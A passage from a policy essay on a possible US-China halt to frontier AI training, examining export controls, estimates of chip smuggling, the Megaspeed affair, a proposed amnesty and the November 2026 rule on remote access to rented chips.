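Amodei wants the United States to slow down and also to keep its advantage in chips. He told an interviewer in Davos in January, months before the first pacing essay, that selling H200s to China was "crazy" and a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The September essay urged the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access. It also suggests that developers could gain time for safety work without giving up America's lead. Anthropic has argued more broadly that democracies should set the rules for AI, and that they already have the computing power to do so if they don't help the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

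The request follows from Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI first. Rhodium Group's version of the reasoning doesn't depend on views about democracy. It holds that if AI that builds AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if something slows China as well.

But the plan treats the two countries' chip stocks very differently. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei had considered two ways to pace development. One was to limit the computing power companies use for research on stronger models, and the other was to block models that reach dangerous levels of ability without matching safeguards. In November he chose the second. Parekh points out that this, unlike a cap on computing power, doesn't directly reduce demand for chips. American companies waiting for their models to be approved could keep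 buying chips that Chinese companies could not buy at all.

Chinese critics noticed the imbalance in September. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) collects their replies. China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that the United States seeks "technological hegemony", and so treated one chief executive's opinion as American policy. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. Xiang said Amodei accepted that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wanted to slow China down and openly sought a larger American lead.

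Two other researchers questioned Anthropic's motives and role. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, chose all three researchers, so their agreement is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese researchers generally think.

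Xiang's objection is strong against a mutual halt that kept Amodei's export controls. China would have to stop training and accept a lasting shortage of chips, in return for a promise from a rival with several times as many chips. The objection is weaker against what Amodei proposed in September, which was mainly a slowdown among democracies. The democracies could slow down and keep their export controls whether or not China agreed. Amodei's commercial interest gives Chinese officials an easy reason to ignore his argument, but it doesn't determine whether he is right.

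### Controls as a bargaining tool

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree with the Chinese critics that China won't accept a deal on pacing AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development and use the threat to obtain a deal that binds both sides, which their subtitle describes as trading "throttling for pacing". Export controls are the obvious means of throttling. Amodei would keep them in place while talking to China about safety, but in this exchange Washington would have to offer to relax them.

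Naval history partly supports their premise. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit on battleship tonnage that was three-fifths of the limit for the United States or Britain. In the 1930s it demanded equality, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. But Japan had accepted the lower limit for more than a decade, so China might agree to a temporary disadvantage, particularly if the terms included a date for reducing it.

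Whether the threat would work depends on how much China needs what the United States withholds. By Rhodium Group's figures, strict controls could deprive Chinese firms of 70% of the computing power they would otherwise have in 2030 if Chinese production stayed weak, or 40% if it were strong. A 70% loss is a strong reason to negotiate, but that reason weakens as Chinese production grows, so American leverage is probably greatest now, before Huawei and its suppliers have expanded.

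Offering H200s would give Washington little leverage, because Beijing is already holding back chips that Washington has approved and is unlikely to make concessions to import more. Manufacturing equipment would be a much better offer because it would help China produce its own chips, but it would also be the hardest concession for Washington to reverse. A shipment of 100,000 H200s adds 100,000 H100-equivalents once, while a chip factory keeps adding to the stock every year, including after the halt.

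Huang and others who oppose tighter controls argue that such controls would only speed up China's move to self-reliance, and that sales keep China dependent on American technology. This dependence would give the United States only limited leverage to enforce a halt. If China began a forbidden training run, the United States could refuse to deliver more chips, but the chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working. If China could finish the run in a month, the loss of next year's deliveries would do little to deter it. Dependence is more useful against slow violations, such as a gradual build-up beyond what a side has declared.

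The threat could also fail because China doubts the offer, and two recent events give it reason to. Washington approved H200 sales in January but is now under pressure from Congress to end them, and the November rule came shortly before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. If Chinese leaders expect controls to tighten whatever they do, they gain nothing by agreeing to a halt.

### Whether refusing to sell is hostile

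A pledge that covers only training does not oblige either side to sell chips to the other. The International Court of Justice said in the 1986 Nicaragua case that a state need not continue trade longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it, as the United States' friendship treaty with Nicaragua did. China complained to the World Trade Organization about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organisation could not review questions of national security. Refusing to sell chips during a halt would therefore be unfriendly but probably not a breach.

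The same reading also protects the buyer. If American officials defended their export controls on the ground that the pledge doesn't mention chips, they could not consistently call Huawei's growing output a breach of it.

Timing also affects how hostile the controls would seem to China. China would enter a halt knowing which controls already existed, so it would have trouble calling them a betrayal later. It could more easily object to new controls imposed during the halt. The strict scenario doubles the ratio of US to Chinese chip stocks in 2027. The United States could produce the same ratio by doubling its own stock while China's stayed the same, and Chinese officials would surely demand an explanation for that.

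The two ways of doubling the gap have quite different effects on safety. Doubling the American stock would halve America's breakout time, while cutting off China's supply would lengthen China's breakout time and leave America's unchanged. A government that supported the halt because it feared AI escaping human control could therefore welcome cutting off China's supply and oppose doubling the American stock. But America's breakout time would stay the same only if the chips China doesn't get are never made or go to third countries. Where chips are scarce, American companies would probably buy many of them, which would shorten America's breakout time.

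China has a weaker case for calling a refusal to sell it finished chips hostile, because it is keeping out H200s that the US has licensed for export. Its case is stronger for manufacturing equipment, which it wants and can't get. But in 2025 China tightened its own export controls on rare earths, metals used in chipmaking equipment and many other industries. If refusing to sell chips during a halt were hostile, refusing to sell rare earths to chipmakers would be too.

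Negotiators could address this by keeping both sides' export controls as they were on the day the halt began. Washington could still refuse to license H200s if it was already doing so, and Beijing could still refuse to import them. A new restriction would require notice and a stated reason, such as evidence that the other side was hiding chips. China would still begin with far fewer chips, but it would know that the United States could not use the halt to widen the gap by cutting off supply.

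## Smuggled chips

By most estimates, smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips into China despite US export controls. If this continued during a halt, American officials who learned of it would probably call it cheating. It would violate American export law, but that wouldn't automatically make it a breach of an agreement between the US and China.

A pledge that covers only training doesn't forbid smuggling chips. Buyers and sellers in China may not be breaking Chinese law either, since selling controlled chips is legal there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Smuggling breaks a halt only if the terms limit each side's chips or require each side to declare them. Even then, a halt binds governments, and most smugglers are private traders. Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for private people's conduct only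 if it directs or controls that conduct or adopts it as its own. Negotiators who wanted to hold the Chinese government responsible for private smuggling would have to add a duty to look for smuggled chips and report them.

### Estimates from sellers and known cases

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early estimate from sellers' advertisements. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per whole-server listing and 400 per single-card listing. That implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two of them can advertise the same chips. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) combined these data with press reports and estimated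 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates 660,000, with a 90% confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the scale of smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment is largely guesswork. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25% of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. For every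 100 chips in known cases, the true number would be 400 under the central assumption, but could be anywhere from 125 to 1,000.

Epoch AI made an estimate from the buyers' end by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the supply end. The two results are close, but all these estimates draw on shared sources. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's count of sellers follows the CNAS model. Two cases, involving the American server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of allegations.

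### Estimates from trade statistics

Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis look for smuggling in customs records. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap arises without smuggling, because China records the country where a machine was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships the machine to. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia to China is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

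The gap shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but not what is inside them. Nanos and colleagues infer the contents from the price. They divide the value of the Indonesian and Malaysian trade by the number of units and get an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which they think only AI servers could explain. The average rose sharply in 2026. They estimate that year's trade at $11 billion or more, approximately.

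The price is good evidence that the shipments include AI chips, but weaker evidence of how many. The customs category also includes general-purpose servers, which the controls don't cover, and a few racks costing millions of dollars each could raise the average price of a large shipment of ordinary machines. Some expensive imports are lawful. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China. At $30,000 each they would be worth $1.2 billion, so even if the $11 billion included all of them, most of that sum would be unexplained. China's figures are more believable because an importer who breaks no Chinese law has little reason to lie to Chinese customs.

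A narrower comparison, in Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, gives a smaller sum of $3.2 billion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap has the same weakness as the SemiAnalysis figure, since customs officials in two countries can record the same lawful shipment differently.

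### What 1.5 gigawatts means in chips

The largest claim comes from SemiAnalysis's own data, which the firm sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. For years the firm has seen more chips leave the supply chain than reported data centres outside China can account for. Chips in warehouses or unreported data centres would also add to that difference.

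Converting gigawatts into H100-equivalents requires an assumption about the power each chip uses. Including its share of server and cooling power, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts and a B200 about 2.

| Assumption | Power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All H100s, with servers and cooling | 1.4 kW | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Half H100s and half B200s, with servers and cooling | 1.7 kW | 880,000 | 1.4 million |
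| All B200s, with servers and cooling | 2 kW | 750,000 | 1.7 million |
| All H100s, chips alone | 0.7 kW | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| All B200s, chips alone | 1 kW | 1.5 million | 3.4 million |

The most reasonable single figure is 1.4 million H100-equivalents, because analysts usually quote the power of a whole data centre and smugglers have handled both generations of chip. The Super Micro case is a rough check on this figure. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI counts these as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Grunewald calculates that they would need over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power at most 2.1 million H100-equivalents.

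A total of 1.4 million is twice Epoch AI's median, but Epoch AI's estimate runs only to the end of 2025. Its median number of chips for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000, which would need about 0.8 gigawatts. At the price per chip in the Super Micro case, $11 billion would buy another 350,000 chips, which would need about 0.6 gigawatts. Together they would need 1.4 gigawatts, so the two estimates may be compatible. The agreement is rough because it treats the whole $11 billion as smuggled AI chips.

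Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3% of the world's, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which is fair from the company's position given the small global share.

### Prosecutions

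The US Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars.

The largest case involves Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced in March that three people, including a co-founder of the company, had been indicted on charges of conspiring to sell servers worth billions of dollars to buyers in China. Epoch AI points out that the indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers all the way to China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion total arrived.

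Courts have confirmed far less smuggling than prosecutors allege. One plea deal on Epoch AI's list covers 1,776 H100s, about 1% of the chips in all the listed cases. In Singapore, the head of another cloud company has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Prosecutions are therefore good evidence that smuggling happens but a poor measure of its scale. They also come long after the chips have moved. The servers that prosecutors traced to China moved in April and May 2025, almost a year before the indictment, and a side with enough chips could train a forbidden model many times over in a year.

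### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that some of the chips had gone to China. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reports that Grunewald cites. An Nvidia audit found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many it had found in those warehouses.

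The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. He resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Within hours, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported. The department's notice cites a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) observes, does not state that any chips were diverted.

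Megaspeed denies smuggling, but the American criminal investigation continues. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence, though they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning.

Nvidia also denies wrongdoing. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. This statement covers only what Nvidia believed about its buyers and leaves open whether the chips reached China. According to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, he had for years been certain that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips there. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*,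 quotes the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks as saying that Huang agreed under oath, two days before the Senate hearing, that some had been diverted to China.

American officials have investigated Megaspeed for more than two years, with the seller's help, but have still not said publicly how many of its chips reached China, if any did. A government that accused its rival of hiding chips during a halt might have to act on evidence no better than this.

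### What secrecy proves

A buyer who hides chips appears to be hiding something else too, such as a forbidden model. The secrecy is weaker evidence of this if honest buyers would also hide their chips.

Stricter export controls make smuggling weaker evidence that a buyer plans forbidden training. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 Chinese companies want restricted chips, 100 of them for forbidden training and 900 for ordinary business. If Washington bars all sales, all 1,000 have to buy secretly, so the chance that a secret purchase is for forbidden training stays at 10%. If any company could instead buy the same chips openly for a monitored data centre, perhaps 90 of the 100 would still buy secretly, but only 45 of the 900 would. A secret purchase would then have a 67% chance of being for forbidden training.

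Much of the known trade looks commercial. Journalists found dozens of sellers on public marketplaces, where a government building a secret reserve would be unlikely to advertise. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A Chinese maker of electrical appliances placed a $120 million order through a broker. Epoch AI counts that order as 2,400 H100s, which would take more than two and a half years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run. Buyers have sometimes paid one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, as one would expect when demand is strong and lawful supply is short.

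But commercial demand can include demand for training. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings. Before a halt, an AI company would want such chips partly to train better models, and nobody could tell from the purchase whether the company would stop training when the halt began.

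The Chinese state may also be involved. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, cites a New York Times report that China's Ministry of State Security has made getting around controls on AI technology a national priority. If the report is right, Beijing can't credibly blame the smuggling on a few private criminals. But the policy isn't evidence that China plans to break a halt, because no halt existed when the ministry adopted it, and a government that thinks the controls are unjust would want to get around them anyway. Beijing has also kept out most of the H200s that Washington has licensed, so some Chinese companies may be hiding their purchases from Chinese officials too.

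How the chips are used after they arrive would be better evidence of intent. A company that uses smuggled chips to serve chatbot customers suggests a commercial motive, which is much harder to attribute to a military unit that keeps 50,000 of them linked together and serves no customers.

### Before a halt, during it and after a declaration

Smuggling before a halt can't breach it, but the smuggled chips would still be in China when the halt began, and nobody would know how many there were. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding the low smuggling estimate of 290,000 gives an American lead of nearly 9:1, while adding the high estimate of 1.6 million reduces it to about 5:1. The Americans would therefore be negotiating without knowing the size of their lead. If the terms required each side to declare its whole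 stock, China would breach them by leaving out the smuggled chips.

Smuggling during a halt is more serious, because the stock would grow after both sides had agreed to hold back. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about 24 days if their owners could gather and link them. If the halt didn't require each side to declare its chips, smuggling would still be only a warning sign. If it did, much would depend on how Beijing responded to evidence from Washington of a hidden shipment. If Chinese officials found the chips, sealed them and added them to the declared total, the shipment would look like a crime by traders. If they denied everything and blocked an inspection, Washington could reasonably treat the chips as the Chinese government's own.

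A ban on smuggling alone would also be one-sided, because American companies can lawfully buy as many Nvidia chips as they can afford. A ban on undeclared chips would bind both countries equally, since an American company could leave a warehouse out of its declaration as easily as a Chinese company could, with the same effect on breakout time.

If the owner of smuggled chips later declares them, the smuggling is still an offence under American law, but most of the harm to the halt disappears because the other side can count the chips, ask what they are for and monitor them. The owner gives up a real advantage only if the declaration is unprompted. If it comes a week after inspectors have found the building that houses the chips, the other side should ask what else has not been declared.

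### An amnesty for declared chips

Owners of smuggled chips won't declare them if the result is confiscation or arrest. An amnesty would let them keep their chips if they declared them within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days from the start of a halt. The chips would count towards China's total and go into monitored data centres. Washington would promise not to prosecute the owners, use their declarations as evidence against them, or treat the declared chips as a breach.

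An amnesty could appeal to a commercial owner. If owners lose any hidden chip that is discovered, and the chance of discovery is 25%, hiding a chip costs a quarter of its value on average. That chance is the same as Epoch AI's central assumption for the smuggling trade. An owner who cared only about money would accept an amnesty that cost less than that quarter, even one with a fee. Declared chips would also be easier to repair and resell.

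After the amnesty, any chips still hidden would also be more likely to belong to someone who wanted to keep them out of the count, because ordinary businesses would have had a safe way to declare theirs.

One objection to an amnesty is that it rewards smugglers. Companies that obeyed the law would see competitors keep illegally bought chips, and traders who expected an amnesty would rush to bring in more before it began. Setting the cut-off date before the talks became public would limit the rush, as it would for outstanding orders. Owners could lie about when a chip arrived in China, but a chip that left the factory after the cut-off date can't have arrived before it. The amnesty should also happen only once, since people who expect a second one have little reason to use the first.

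A more serious problem is that China could declare some of the chips and hide the rest. A declaration of 300,000 H100-equivalents would fall within Epoch AI's range and might be honest. But if the true number were 660,000, the hidden 360,000 could finish a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about a month, and China would have gained a reputation for openness. Libya similarly declared only part of its chemical weapons stockpile in 2004, after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi found and declared more in 2011. An amnesty therefore can't replace the search for hidden chips, although it would leave inspectors with fewer to look for.

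An amnesty for owners who declare smuggled chips would also embarrass both governments. Washington would have to forgive smuggling that Congress is demanding it stop, weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its rules in November. Beijing would have to admit how heavily its AI industry relies on American chips. To make this easier, each owner could report confidentially to a joint body, which would publish only the national total. The United States would give up some prosecutions, but it would learn the location of hundreds of thousands of chips that its investigators have been unable to find in several years.

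## Rented chips: computing power without possession

A company can train a model on chips it never owns or imports by using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, which is called remote access. Chinese companies have rented many Nvidia chips this way in Southeast Asia, including from Megaspeed. Until November 2026, American rules required a licence to sell those chips to Chinese companies, but generally not to rent the chips to them.

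### How renting works

The owner installs and links the chips in a data centre and sells time on them, by the hour or under a contract that reserves a whole cluster for a year or more. The customer sends its program and training data over the internet, runs the job remotely, and downloads the finished model. The 17 trillion tokens of text for a 10^26 FLOP run come to roughly 70 terabytes, which take about 16 hours to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second line. The finished model, with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, takes less than half an hour to download over the same line.

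Renting is also much cheaper than buying if the customer needs the chips only briefly. At 50% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 56 million H100-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, renting that time costs about $110 million. A company would need 50,000 chips of its own to finish the same run in 46 days. At $30,000 each, they would cost $1.5 billion, not counting the data centre.

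A count of the chips on Chinese soil misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the rented chips were in Malaysia, for example, Malaysian customs would record their arrival, and inspectors who searched every data centre in Inner Mongolia would not find them. The count would also miss chips that Chinese companies own abroad, which may be numerous because Beijing makes its companies keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland.

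### The American rule of November 2026

The gap in American law dated back to at least 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. It repeated this advice in 2014. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre could therefore give a customer remote access to chips that required a licence to ship to that customer's country.

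The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Because it is an interim final rule, it did so before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

The main part of the rule still regulates the supply of chips rather than the rental of computing power. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "a significant volume of computing power", directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says that more than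 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, although Johnson describes the restriction as one on data centres in those countries. The bureau will consider applications case by case, so it can still approve a rental to a Chinese company.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At 50% utilisation, 760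 H100s would need more than eight years for a 10^26 FLOP training run but about a month for a 10^24 FLOP run.

An owner can't avoid the threshold by dividing one large service among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centres", which share resources and balance their workloads as one. The owner or operator also needs a licence if a data centre imports chips for Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. A data centre that was already serving such customers before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already in transit have a separate 30-day grace period.

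Under another part of the rule, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers more likely than most countries to pass chips on. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption doesn't extend to the rule on customers, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence unless it knows that it will rent enough of them to Chinese companies.

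Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or a social media site shows its users, are exempt from the rule on customers because the bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. But a customer could use a cluster to rank videos and then, a month later, use it to train a language model. The operator would then need a licence if it knew about the change.

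The rule also tightens the checks that foreign chip factories and packaging companies must make on some of their customers, and it formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. If a host country tolerates evasion, Washington may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status for that country in the export control system.

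### What the rule leaves open

Chips inside the United States are the largest gap. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover delivering chips from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Texas. A Chinese company can apparently still rent from or own a data centre in the United States, though the government can review foreign investments on other grounds. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, a bill on renting from providers based in the United States, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

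The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access itself, including, it seems, access to chips on American soil. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. It has apparently not become law. The November rule relies on the department's existing power to regulate the movement of chips, and officials would have had little reason to take this indirect route if Congress had given them power over rentals.

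Small rentals are also still exempt from the rule on customers. A Chinese company could rent 50,000 H100s without a licence if it spread them over at least 66 data centres that had no links with one another and no other customers from the listed countries. It couldn't easily use them for one large training run, because copies of a trillion-parameter model have to pool about two terabytes of adjustments at each step, which would take nearly three minutes even over a line of 100 gigabits a second. Developers can pool the adjustments less often, with some loss of quality. But small experiments, and the practice attempts that models now learn from, don't need fast links between sites. A company could rent chips for these in many places and keep its own best cluster for the final run.

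The rule also doesn't stop other companies from running Chinese models. Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, count at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. These services spread Chinese models and bring their developers revenue, but they don't give the developers control over the chips. If a halt allowed inference, there would be no reason to count these services as part of China's computing power.

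### Whose chips are they?

Any halt that limits chips, or merely compares the two sides' stocks, needs a rule for assigning rented chips to a country. It could go by where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them, or where the user's parent company is based. Suppose a Chinese company rents 50,000 H100s in Malaysia from a Singaporean owner. The results depend on whether it signs the contract itself or through a subsidiary in Singapore:

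| Basis for counting | The Chinese company rents directly | Its Singaporean subsidiary rents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location of the chips | Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Owner | Singapore | Singapore |
| User | China | Singapore |
| User's parent company | China | China |

If the United States and China were the only countries in the halt, counting chips by location or owner would assign these 50,000 to neither side. Yet the Chinese company could use them to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 46 days. Under the November rule, the chips total about 66 times the threshold. The Singaporean owner would now need a licence to bring them into Malaysia, both because it isn't American and because of who its customer is. Renting through the subsidiary wouldn't help, since the rule is based on the ultimate parent company.

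Location is still the easiest thing to check. A data centre for 50,000 H100s uses about 70 megawatts, so it is hard to hide, and the host government can send in inspectors or cut the power. The AI Diffusion Rule would have counted chips partly by location. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance for the rule, *advanced compute resources*, licensed chips counted against the host country's allocation, but some approved companies had their own allocations. A halt could count chips by location if the main host countries joined it. Malaysia, for example, would then be answerable for what ran in its data centres, whoever the customer was.

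Chips could be counted by owner, since ownership is recorded in invoices and accounts, and the owner can cut off a customer. But this would exaggerate the American total, because American companies own data centres all over the world, and every chip they rented to a Chinese company would count as American. Beijing would probably favour this method, and Washington would favour counting by user, which would count the same chips as Chinese.

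Counting chips by user comes closest to the purpose of a halt, since the user decides what the chips do. But rentals can change from hour to hour, so a count on a fixed date would miss a company that rented 100,000 chips for three weeks between counts. The two sides could instead add up each company's chip-hours from all sellers over several months. A company that had bought 56 million hours of H100 time would have had enough for a 10^26 FLOP run, whether it used 5,000 chips or 100,000. Chips without a customer would not be counted for anyone, even though someone could rent them the next morning, so the two sides could count them towards the owner until then.

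Checking where a customer's parent company is based prevents a company from hiding behind a foreign subsidiary, and regulators already do this. A January licensing rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires some exporters to list remote users of their chips who are in China or several other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The test still depends on knowing who the customer really is. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur might not disclose its customers, and a Chinese company could move its head office to Singapore while its engineers stayed in Shanghai.

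The user's parent company is probably the best basis for the main count, but a single total can mislead. Suppose the owner in the example were American. If the US government decided to break the halt, it could tell the owner to cut off the Chinese customer and use the chips for its own forbidden training run. Counting the chips only as Chinese would understate America's capacity for a breakout. It is safer to report rented chips separately, naming both the user's parent company and the owner, so that each side can see which chips the other could use and which it could take back from customers.

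The same choice affects the ban on training. Unless the pledge covers runs that a country's companies and their subsidiaries order anywhere in the world, a Chinese company could get around it by training in Malaysia.

### Cutting off a renter

The owner of a cluster can cut off a customer within minutes by closing its accounts, so rented chips are less dangerous during a halt than the same number of owned ones. Washington can't switch off chips that China owns and runs at home, but it might be able to stop a forbidden run on rented chips in Malaysia by phoning their owner.

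Suppose the owner cuts off the Chinese company 15 days into its 46-day run on the 50,000 chips, when the run is about a third complete. The company doesn't necessarily lose that work, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model. A full copy with everything needed to resume takes up at most 16 terabytes, which the company could transfer to China in under four hours. If it had 50,000 suitable chips elsewhere, it could then finish the run in another 31 days, so the cutoff would stop the run only if the company had no other chips.

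Somebody also has to notice the training run in time. The cluster's owner can see how much power it draws and how much data moves between the chips. Training keeps thousands of chips working in step around the clock, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with the number of people using it, so an owner who looked would have a fair idea of what the chips were doing. But the owner would also be earning $2.4 million a day from the contract, at $2 per chip per hour, and would have made no commitments to either government.

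Washington can make owners more attentive by threatening their supply of new chips, and the November rule relies heavily on that threat. But the rule gives existing services 90 days to get a licence, nearly twice as long as the run in the example. A halt would need a much faster procedure, perhaps a clause in every large rental contract requiring the owner to suspend access as soon as a joint body asked.

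Renting chips for permitted work can also free a company's own chips for forbidden training, just as buying more can, so rented chips have to count towards a side's total even if nobody ever trains on them. If a company moved its chatbot to rented chips in Malaysia and used the freed chips at home for training, ending the rental would take the chatbot offline but leave the training running. The threat of ending the rental might still deter a government that cared about the chatbot's users, but it couldn't stop a determined one.

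Renting is also dangerous because it is fast. A renter can start within days if an owner has spare capacity, while a buyer has to wait at least four months for chips to arrive and a data centre to open. Contracts with a dozen sellers would look like ordinary business to each of them, and only someone who saw all the contracts would notice the total. But spare clusters large enough for a frontier run are rare, because owners usually reserve them for big customers long in advance. Renting is therefore a much more reliable way to add a few thousand chips quickly in many places than to get a hundred thousand in one.

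After the halt, too, a renter would be in a weaker position than an owner. A Chinese company could immediately begin a larger training run on chips it owned. If it rented them, the owner might refuse to renew the contract, or Washington might refuse the licence.

### Dependence as leverage

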